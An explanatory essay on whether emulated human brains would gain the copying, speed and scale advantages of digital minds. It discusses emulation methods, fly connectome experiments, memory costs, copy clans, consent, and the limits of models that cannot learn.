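# Would emulated or uploaded humans share the copying and speed advantages of digital minds?

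## The argument that emulated humans would also be digital minds

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to reproduce a brain in software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain did. A running model of a human brain is called an emulation or upload, which *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) shortens to "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most complete models so far are of worms and flies. Emulation comes up in arguments about AI because an emulated human would run on the same kind of machine as an AI system, and so might gain the same practical advantages.

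An AI system is a file of numbers and a program that uses them, so its owner can copy the file to a second machine and run the system on both. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast this with human reproduction, which takes nine months. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds the two or three decades before a baby can do productive work. A copy of a trained digital mind can start work at once and costs only the hardware it runs on.

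Computer chips run through billions of cycles a second, millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer from this that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Sotala points out that even a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

Enhancing a biological brain would not provide these copying and speed advantages. If a drug, a genetic change or an implant doubled someone's memory, they would still have a single brain with neurons that fire at biological rates. A second person would need a separate treatment and would still have to learn the first person's job from the beginning. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

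Some implants would be hard to distinguish from emulation. Sotala mentions "exocortices", devices that would gradually take over the work of the cortex, and Chalmers describes tiny robots that would replace neurons one at a time until all the processing had moved to a computer. An implant that replaces the whole brain is a slow way of making an emulation. Until then, the remaining biological part limits the mind's speed and is hard to copy.

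### The reply from emulation

The reply is that copying and speed are advantages of software, and that a human mind could be software too. Several sources support different parts of this argument.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the technical case in their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They wrote that the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense, and that individuals might gain back-up copies of themselves. For the economics they cited Hanson, who had been writing about it since 1994. Hanson describes training one em (an emulated human) to do a job, then copying it a million times. A "kilo-em" would run at a thousand times human speed and a "milli-em" at a thousandth. Chalmers treats uploading, followed by enhancement of the upload, as a way for people to match machines. Sotala classes both uploads and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all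 the cognitive work that humans can) as "digital minds", and lists advantages that both would have over biological humans.

The roadmap is evidence about whether emulation is feasible, but hardly any evidence about whether emulations could compete with AI, because the 2007 workshop deliberately left out social and economic consequences. The roadmap also names AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. *The Age of Em* works out what sort of economy would follow if emulations were cheap to make, their owners could copy them and they could run at many speeds. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. Without that assumption, it is unclear why anyone would hire so many emulations.

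### What makes a model an emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, recreates its instruction set and timing closely enough to run the original software unchanged. The emulator reproduces only the level at which the programs work, so it does not model the electrical behaviour of the old chips. This example is from *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, an article by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation.

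Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. At time t, the brain has state x(t), inputs I and output O(t). Rule f gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and rule g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of the system has been matched to a state of the brain.

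No brain model could meet that standard exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the model's starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A good emulation would behave as the original might have, even though it would not predict what the original does next.

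Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrate it with a diary. A large language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation because it doesn't answer for the same underlying reasons as the person would, as an emulation does.

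A chatbot that imitates someone's style already has every advantage of software, since its owner can copy it and run it on faster chips. But it is an AI system, so its success would not be evidence about whether humans can have those advantages.

### Scan, model, run

The first of three steps in making an emulation is to scan a preserved brain. In the method Zanichelli and colleagues describe, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses. The process destroys the brain, and it records shape much better than chemistry because electron microscope images give little information about the receptors and ion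 channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires.

Next, researchers fit a functional model, the equations that describe how neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. They can tune the equations until the model reproduces recordings from living tissue, where those exist. Otherwise they have to infer the missing values from structure, and many different values may fit the same structure. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that researchers could do this without knowing why a brain is intelligent. A complete inventory of its parts, with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough. That is the approach's main appeal, although they grant that researchers need some theory to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

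The last step is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings. When a brain moves its body, the senses pick up something different, and this new input changes the next movement.

An experiment on fruit flies combines the three steps on a small scale. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the connectome of one fly into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, used an earlier model's parameters without tuning them, and connected the network to a simulated body. The virtual fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, so that each neuron kept its number of connections but changed partners, the figure fell to 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it fell to 2%. The fly's success therefore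 depended on both its particular wiring and its sensory feedback.

The wiring alone did not produce all of the behavior in the experiment. Two fixed rules linked the network to the body, and one of them converted the firing of leg neurons into a ready-made forward gait, so the stepping did not come from the wiring. The fly's escape circuit also failed at its last link, between the neuron that triggers take-off and the neuron that drives the jump. In a living fly, an electrical connection helps carry this signal, but the connectome does not record that connection. The signal got through only after the researchers added a substitute by hand.

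### How much detail, and whose brain

A model's fidelity level describes how much biological detail it includes. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules like those in early AI programs down to quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, simple units that fire when their input is strong enough. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages inside each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Computing requirements rise steeply with the level of detail. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought that emulation would require a level between 4 and 6, while two suspected that early emulations might have to include detail down to protein complexes. The group was small, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the question as unresolved in 2025.

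The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that below some level, finer detail makes no difference to what happens above it. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser without following every atom, but they can't ignore the small scales in turbulent water, where small eddies keep disturbing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this respect.

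An emulation's fidelity is separate from whose brain it reproduces. A generic emulation would behave and learn like a typical human, and its makers could assemble it from many people's data. A personality-preserving emulation would have the memories, skills and character of one particular person. This difference led to a public dispute in March 2026, after the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Posts on social media presented it as an uploaded animal. Carboncopies Foundation objected that pre-programmed routines in the body did the walking and grooming, so even random signals could have looked like behaviour. It also asked whether the model carried the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual fly, and said that if it did not, "it is a generic model, not an upload".

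Eon Systems concedes most of this in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Learning, plasticity (the changes in synapses on which lasting memory depends) and internal states such as hunger were largely missing from the virtual fly, and its walking came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The shuffled network that Minnick and colleagues tested is a good answer to the worry about random signals, since the same body mostly failed with the wrong wiring. It does not answer the question about memory, and neither do their learning experiments, which trained the model afresh and did not look for anything the fly had learned while alive.

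For humans, the reply usually requires emulation that preserves a particular person's personality. Someone who proposes to make a thousand copies of a trusted engineer wants that engineer's knowledge and judgement. A generic emulation would be a digital mind with a human design, but it would lack any particular person's training or record of good conduct, and creating it would not make any living person faster. Personality-preserving emulation could also be much harder to achieve. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which governments ban more advanced AI and developers turn to brain emulation because the ban does not cover it. Even in that scenario, uploading particular people remains "a large technological leap" beyond anything in prospect.

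An emulation could do a job such as engineering whether or not it was conscious or the same person as its original. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise hold that filling a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumption. Chalmers leans towards thinking that an emulation would be conscious, but is unsure whether it would be the same person.

### Five claims inside the reply

"Emulations would be digital minds too" sounds like one claim. It contains at least five, and each needs its own evidence:

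- People could copy emulations.
- Emulations could run much faster than human brains.
- They could run in large numbers.
- They will arrive in time, before AGI or soon after it.
- Purpose-built AI, meaning AI that engineers design and train directly, will not outclass them.

Someone who argues only that emulations would share the advantages of software has to defend the claims about copying, speed and numbers. They have to defend all five claims if they conclude that humans could therefore keep up with AI.

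Copying is the safest of these advantages to assume, because it follows almost directly from an emulation being software. Speed is less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference", and that difference could make it faster or slower. Comparing chips with neurons gives less support for fast emulations than it seems to, because it matches one processor cycle with one neuron firing, while an emulation would need a great many operations for every neuron it models.

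The number of copies that could run at once depends on how much computing power each one needs, so an estimate for "digital minds" in general may not apply to emulated humans. Sotala estimates that a digital mind that took over a large network of hijacked personal computers could run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming each copy needs 10^13 arithmetic operations per second. That may be reasonable for an efficient AI system. But Sotala also quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's range for an upload running in real time, which starts at 10^18 operations per second. Multiplying 12,000 by 10^13 (a calculation Sotala does not make) gives 1.2 × 10^17 for the whole network, about an eighth of what a single upload would need at the bottom of that range.

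Experts who contributed to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon. They thought that emulations, if they came at all, would probably arrive in the distant future, after AGI, or both. Hanson assumes the reverse order, with emulations arriving before AGI.

Even if emulations came early, they would still have to be compared with purpose-built AI. Sotala groups the two together but also explains why they might perform very differently. An emulation has to reproduce every relevant detail of a brain that evolved under biological constraints, whereas AI designers can use any algorithm that works, so their systems may need far less computing power. Designers can also make an AI easy to understand and modify, while an emulation that wanted to improve itself would have to start from a brain that neuroscientists might not yet understand.

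## What copying would give an emulation, and what it would not

At any instant, an emulation is a long list of numbers that record things like the strength of each synapse and the voltage of each neuron. If a machine can save that list and load it again, the emulation's owner can do several things that nobody can do with a living brain.

### What a stored brain state allows

The simplest benefit of copying is a backup. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that an upload whose hardware failed could resume on a new machine from its latest saved state, losing only its experiences since then. Pausing works similarly. The machine stops computing the brain's next state, and when it restarts, the emulation notices only that the clock has jumped. If the owner loads a saved state on a second machine while the first keeps running, there are two identical minds, which diverge as their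 experiences differ. The owner can also branch a copy for a single task, then delete or archive it afterward.

All this takes few resources compared with raising another person, but it does take some. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo based on rough calculations made with the help of the AI model Claude, estimates the size of the list at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). That is about 170 trillion synapses multiplied by the bytes each one needs. In 1994 Hanson had assumed 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, so the newer figure is 24 to 40 times larger.

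In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. An emulation running at human speed would have to write 10 terabytes a second to save 3 petabytes every five minutes. At the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, each archive would cost $60,000 a month to keep. (The write speed and monthly cost are calculated here from those figures.) An operator could save only the synapses that had changed, and Hanson assumes much cheaper hardware, so his claim may well hold in the world he describes. At present-day prices, an owner would have to choose which states to keep.

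### Training one worker and copying the skill

Copying saves money because a person has to be trained only once. If training costs $1 million and the owner makes a thousand copies, training adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

In Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, an investor offers to lend a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer the price of its hardware. The lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy could repay the loan from its wages and still have a life worth living. While wages stay above that minimum, making more copies is profitable, and each new copy pushes wages down until they settle near the lowest wage that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs. Copying therefore makes legal work cheap without making the individual copies rich. Hanson thinks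 that people could still gain overall if they owned shares in the firms that lent the money.

Like software companies, whoever paid for the training would want to recover the cost by charging more than the hardware costs to run. That works only if someone limits the number of copies.

Copying could also improve training. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing them all, and copying the best performer for the next round. Experimenters could test software changes that mimic drugs or neurosurgery in the same way. Shulman grants that most of these changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on deleting the failures.

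A copied worker would still have to learn the details of a new job. Hanson observed that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and that every job is a little different. A copied lawyer would know contract law but not the new firm's clients. Brains also become less flexible with experience. In *The Age of Em*, emulations can no longer compete with younger ones after a few centuries of subjective time, so an employer would need to keep archived copies of a worker from before it became too inflexible.

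### Clans and superorganisms

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. Its members know each other extremely well, and he expects them to trust each other more than identical twins do. Clans would therefore borrow money, negotiate over work and accept legal liability as a unit. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans.

Within a clan, "spurs" would do much of the work. A spur is a copy that an em makes at the start of a working day and that ends or retires by the end of the day. Many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour. Hanson estimates that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but would lose whatever a longer-lived worker would have learned from the task.

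Spurs would also let an em show a colleague that the facts supported its case without revealing those facts. Each could put a spur into the same sealed computer, which would output only a single bit. The em's spur would tell the colleague's spur everything it knew, and the bit would indicate whether the colleague's spur now agreed.

Shulman extends the idea of cooperation between copies to a "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers can learn what those loyalties are by putting some copies through staged situations and inspecting their software. If each copy agrees to be deleted after a short period of work, experience has little time to change its values. The group can then have as many trustworthy workers as its hardware allows.

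Shulman illustrates the result with a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day, so the loss would be routine once it had rebuilt the hardware. Shulman thinks the same cohesion could help rival powers enforce treaties, or could make a totalitarian government permanent.

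Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are only one of many influences on coordination. He argued that firms and families inspire considerable loyalty, nations much less, and that emulations could get most of Shulman's gains through contracts, property rights and trade. Hanson does accept that workers copied from the same intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better. The two therefore disagree mainly about how large the gains would be, and no emulations exist to test this. In 1994 Hanson had suggested that copies might be less unified than expected, because identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and a member of a million-copy family might try even harder to be different.

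### Shared weights and separate brains

One machine can run many conversations with a language model at once from a single copy of its weights, the numbers that developers set in training. This works because the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Each conversation adds only a cache of intermediate results for the text so far.

For example, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. For every token (a word or part of a word), the cache stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of the model's 126 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 5 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

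An emulation learns by changing its own synapses, whereas a language model's conversations all share one set of fixed weights and each keep only a small working state. After a day's work, two copies of an emulation have different synapses, so each copy that goes on learning needs its own full state in memory.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Emulations that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the first conversation or copy | about 815 gigabytes | 3–5 petabytes |
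| Memory for each additional one | about 5 gigabytes | 3–5 petabytes |
| Memory for a thousand at once | about 6 terabytes | 3,000–5,000 petabytes |

The figures in the bottom row differ by a factor of at least 500,000. In practice, an AI company would load the weights several times, because one group of chips can serve only a limited number of people at a reasonable speed. With a separate set of weights for every hundred conversations, the total would rise to about 13 terabytes, which hardly changes the comparison. Larger models wouldn't change it much either. The memo assumes that a frontier model runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and might need 100 or more by 2028–2030. A hundred chips hold 8 terabytes, about 1/375 of 3 petabytes.

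An emulation would need a lot of memory, which is expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

Copies of an emulation that had just branched might share one version of their wiring and long-term synaptic strengths, which change slowly, and store only their differences. But synapses also have short-term values that change within seconds, and those would soon differ between copies. By the memo's count, a synapse takes 16 bytes even in a frozen emulation, one without long-term plasticity, and only 4 of those bytes record the connection, so sharing the wiring alone would save a quarter of the synapse's memory.

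The language model has this advantage because its weights stay fixed. An AI system that learned continuously from each user would also need separate storage for what it learned, though its designers could confine the learning to a small part of the system. A faithful emulation, however, has to learn the way a brain does.

### What separate copies learn

Suppose an engineer's emulation branches into two copies. One spends a year learning Japanese, and the other learning to design bridges. Their owner now has two specialists, but no known way to turn them into one engineer with both skills.

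Combining what two copies had learned would be difficult, even though they began with identical synapses and software could compare them one by one. The two kinds of learning may have changed the same synapses in different directions, and the effect of each change depends on many others. Averaging each synapse's strength across the two brains might preserve neither skill, and some synapses would exist in only one brain. Researchers also poorly understand the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, so they could not work out what a brain that had studied both subjects would look like.

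*3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It claims that copies could almost certainly merge after anything from minutes to months apart, but it describes no method. The claim is more plausible for minutes, when few synapses would have changed and even fewer would have changed in both copies. Hanson placed merging at the end of the upload era, when people might understand the brain's organisation well enough to modify it substantially.

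AI developers already have a way to combine experience. When they train a large model, many machines work on different data at the same time, pool their proposed changes to the weights, and continue from the same updated version. This works because the developers chose a learning rule whose changes they can add together.

If copies can't be merged, an owner has to choose between uniformity and expertise. Workers who are all short-lived copies of one central em stay alike, but innovation would suffer, according to Overcoming Bias. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy that had specialised in it. Copies allowed to specialise become better at their jobs but gradually turn into different people.

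### A thousand copies of one judgement

Copies of one person would share that person's blind spots. If an engineer has never heard of a certain way bridges fail, a thousand copies of that engineer checking a design will all miss the same fault.

If the errors of any two copies have correlation r, a standard statistical formula shows that averaging the judgements of n copies is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A thousand copies are therefore equivalent to about ten independent judgements if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Adding more copies would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real one before emulations exist, and it would surely vary from question to question.

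Hanson expected the lack of diversity to handicap creative work, but thought standardised workers might have an advantage in fields like contract law, where a reputation for consistency is valuable. In *The Age of Em*, work teams combine different thinking styles and sources of information, and each social setting normally has only one member of any clan. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, still describes a more conformist society than today's, because ems spend their time with near-copies of themselves or with members of long-established clans. Drawing teams from many clans would restore some independence, but would require scanning more people.

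A thousand copies of one expert would be a poor substitute for a thousand different experts, because the copies would share the same errors. Instances of one language model also share their errors, so this does not put emulations at a disadvantage to AI.

### Theft and consent

Because an emulation can be copied, it can also be stolen. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, they could make millions of duplicates and torture them into working. Uploads might therefore refuse to travel over data lines, and might prefer bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in. Shulman expects the temptation to pirate emulations to be greater than for any existing software, because labour makes up a much larger share of business costs than software does. A superorganism could trust its own members not to make unauthorised copies, but it would still need protection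 from theft by outsiders.

An emulation's size gives it some protection against theft. Copying a 3-petabyte emulation over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 28 days, whereas copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama's weights would take 11 minutes. A thief with access to the building could avoid the wait by taking the drives.

Consent is a harder problem, because many of the gains depend on ending copies. Hanson's answer is that the original can agree to the terms before a copy is made, for example that it will run for an hour and then end, and the copy will start with the same opinion. Some people might regard the ending as no worse than forgetting a party at which they were drunk. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives,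 and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the survey did not cover the situation of a spur, which ends while a sibling copy carries on.

An hour later, the copy may have changed its mind, since it has its own memories by then and the person who made the agreement will carry on whatever happens to it. Shulman concedes that a self-concerned emulation would prefer to escape. Employers would therefore look for people who did not object. The economist Bryan Caplan asks on Econlib (2016) why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In another Econlib post, he adds that such ems would have no reason to form clans, since they would belong to the teams of their human owners. This is a strong objection to Hanson's picture of clans that bargain on their own behalf, but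 a weaker one to the claim that copying would be profitable.

The law might restrict copying regardless of what the copies wanted. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of a person should share one vote and one set of rights, and that society should either ban the other digital advantages of uploads or attach costs and controls to them. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks this would require surveillance that is difficult to manage.

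### Branching from a rested, trained state

Short-lived copies avoid many of these difficulties. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it works best, after it has learned the job and while it is rested and attentive. Whenever a short task comes up, the owner starts a copy from that saved state and deletes it afterwards, which frees the hardware for another copy. No copy gets tired or needs to sleep. Shulman guesses that this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, one copy can first learn the necessary background, and the owner can then save its state and start more copies from there.

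An engineer's emulation could spend a month studying a large computer program, then save its state on a good morning. Two hundred copies started from that state could each examine one part of the program for an hour, write a report and end. Nobody would have to merge the copies' brains, because the results would come back as text. The original engineer would still need ten hours to read the reports at three minutes each, and anything the copies learned but did not write down would be lost.

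Language models already work in a similar way: each new conversation starts from the same weights, and a model can write notes to pass on what it found to the next conversation. Hour-long emulations would also have little time for their values to drift, and could share more of their long-term state than copies that had been apart for a year. But they would all start with the same blind spots, and someone would have to consent to many more endings.

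Copying helps least with work that depends on long experience, such as a research project in which each year's ideas come from the previous year's failures. For that, the owner needs copies that keep living and learning, each with its own several petabytes of memory.

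## What an emulation must reproduce to think and learn like a person

Most of the gains from copying depend on an emulation's ability to learn. Training one worker and copying the skill requires a model whose synapses change with experience as a living brain's do. Researchers do not yet know how to build such a model, and a connectome supplies only part of the data it would need.

Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any emulation must include at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, an accurate model of neural activity, and the changes in wiring that this activity causes. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

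### What a wiring diagram leaves out

When a signal arrives at a synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and proteins called receptors on the receiving neuron respond to it. Some receptors excite the neuron and others inhibit it, either within a millisecond or through chemical reactions that last for hours. A neuron's ion channels, which let charged atoms through its membrane, determine how easily it fires and how soon it can fire again. Electron microscope images show very little of these proteins, so two synapses that look alike may work quite differently.

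Other signals bypass synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and small proteins called neuropeptides, can spread through surrounding tissue and alter the responses of many neurons. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from *C. elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals spread differently from what models based on anatomy predicted, and experiments with mutant worms suggested that signalling outside synapses was part of the reason.

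Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how fast signals travel and how synapses change. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia and gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, among features whose importance is still poorly understood.

A scan also doesn't contain the rules by which a brain changes. A photograph of a chessboard shows where the pieces are but not how they move. Similarly, a perfect scan would record the strength of each synapse but not how an hour of study would change it.

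Better scanning could fill some of these gaps. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and coloured labels can then mark particular proteins. Researchers might also infer the proteins from a neuron's shape. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and that a neuron's shape reveals its type. If so, researchers could measure each type once and apply the result to every neuron of that type. That might be enough to emulate a generic human brain. But if a person's memories depend on how many receptors each synapse has, an emulation that used typical values for each cell type would lack those memories.

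### From milliseconds to days

The processes that a scan has to capture run at very different speeds, and models of the slow ones are much worse.

| Timescale | What changes | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, firing, fast signals at synapses | Well-tested equations, but mostly unknown values for individual neurons |
| Up to several seconds | Synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with repeated use | Good standard equations, few measured values |
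| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength, changes in gene activity | Rules that fit particular laboratory experiments and may not hold in ordinary life |
| Days to weeks | Growth and loss of synapses, consolidation of memories | Poor |

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations for fast signalling in 1952. The current through one kind of ion channel is I = g(V − E), where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which the current would stop, and g depends on how many channels are open. The same equation works for fast receptors at a synapse. A modeller can treat the maximum value of g at each synapse as nearly constant over a few seconds, but this maximum changes over an hour of learning, so the model needs another rule to calculate the change.

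To find that rule, researchers would like to examine the same synapses before and after an animal learns. But the methods that show every synapse in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can look only once. Recordings from living brains are far from complete. According to Schons, the best ones capture about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl.

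Errors in the slow processes could also be hard to notice. A patient sedated with a benzodiazepine can answer questions during a medical procedure and remember none of it the next day. An emulation with faulty learning rules might seem just as normal in a short conversation.

### Dalrymple's argument about membranes

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who once worked on emulating *C. elegans*, thinks an emulation could omit much of the brain's chemistry. He gives the reasoning in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion with Anders Sandberg and two other participants:

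1. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still.
2. In so short a time, a chemical can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. All other fast signalling must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, which brain tissue can maintain only across a membrane.
5. So the information processing behind thought depends entirely on membranes and synapses.

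If this is right, an emulation can leave out gene networks, the chemical marks on DNA that help control genes, and the microtubules that support a cell's structure.

Dalrymple thinks an emulation would need more than the shapes and connections of membranes. He expects at least dozens of membrane proteins to differ in ways that matter, and wants to measure the density of each one throughout the brain. He estimated about a 70% chance that this would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia would be. He also said researchers could measure both shape and proteins in samples from every brain area and, if shape predicted the proteins, scan the rest of the brain for shape alone.

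The argument is convincing for tasks like recognising a face or answering a simple question. Gene activity may have shaped a neuron over many years, but it can hardly change the neuron in two seconds, so a model can treat its effects as fixed.

The argument's last step, from reactions to thought in general, goes too far. One commenter objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may need synapses to change. Another cited how *C. elegans* learns which temperatures to seek. The worm resets its preference by adjusting signals inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires new proteins. A model of only membranes and synapses might miss this kind of learning.

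Dalrymple largely accepted the objection. He replied that an upload made by any process he knew of probably could not learn or form memories.

### The frozen emulation and patient H.M.

Dalrymple has compared such a frozen emulation to Henry Molaison (H.M.), a well-known patient in memory research. In 1953 surgeons treated Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could still talk, reason and remember much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no new memories of facts or events.

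A frozen emulation would be worse off than H.M. Synapses elsewhere in his brain could still change, and over several days he improved at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. A frozen emulation would not improve at anything, and it could hold a thought only while neural activity and brief changes at its synapses sustained it.

An emulation that could not learn over long periods might still do some jobs well. One commenter on Dalrymple's proposal guessed that an emulation of a gifted student, scanned just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, would score about as well as the student. Another thought this possible, because the student had done most of the learning during months of practice, but noted that the emulation could never learn a new subject that way. By the same reasoning, a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would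 know a great deal of string theory but could not write groundbreaking new papers.

Copies of an emulation that could not learn would have only the skills the person had when scanned. An engineer's emulation, for example, could not get to know a large program before being copied, and its owner could not retrain it when the job changed.

Speeding up an emulation that cannot learn would help even less, because it would only repeat the same few minutes of thought more often. An emulation that learns would gain ten months of experience every month if it ran at ten times human speed.

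Written notes could make up for part of this. Dalrymple says that short stretches of thinking would be enough if "factored cognition" is true, meaning that people can divide hard problems into small pieces and give each to a worker who never sees the whole. He is very unsure whether it is. Language models show how far a system can get with fixed weights and good notes, and they manage much longer tasks now than they did in 2023. But a language model can keep a long document in its working text and refer to any part of it, whereas a frozen emulation would have to reread its notes whenever it lost track. If that happened every ten minutes, and the emulation read 250 words a minute, 1,250 words of notes would use up half of its working time. (Both numbers are assumptions for illustration.)

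### Byrnes's case for understanding the brain first

Dalrymple's plan assumes that researchers can build an emulation by measuring its parts, much as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2008. But the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading* (2023) that emulation will not work until researchers understand what the parts of the brain do and how they do it. He supports making a human connectome because both approaches need one, but he disagrees about what to do after that.

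One of his examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. While a baby suckles, they fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin that makes milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce and could reach these neurons unusually easily, but they still took decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the individual cells. In the model they published in 2008, neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and those chemicals spread through the tissue instead of crossing synapses. Anyone who measured the cells on the usual assumptions would have missed both features.

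Events from hours earlier can also affect how neurons respond. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food in future. A 2015 study that Byrnes cites traced this to two molecular processes in the taste area of the cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one ends about three hours later and the other about eight. Researchers who assumed that only the past few seconds affected these neurons would be unable to make sense of their data.

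Emulated engineers could manage without either ability. Byrnes concedes this about food aversion, but suspects that similar mechanisms support ordinary thought. For instance, he finds it easier to use an idea he was thinking about three hours ago than one he last thought about yesterday.

Byrnes doubts that the brain uses a few kinds of component in many different circuits. If it did, measuring the components would be easier than understanding the circuits. In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. Many receptors throughout the brain set off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything in a cell, including its genes and the rules by which its synapses change. There may be as many odd components to measure as circuits to understand. Byrnes thinks the number of circuits is at most in the low thousands, because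 only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and they have to specify the rest of the body too.

His most important point is that researchers need to know what each circuit is for in order to find mistakes. If the finished simulation does not behave like a person, that knowledge lets them see which circuit has failed and judge whether a missing chemical matters. Without it, they cannot tell which of the model's many omissions is to blame.

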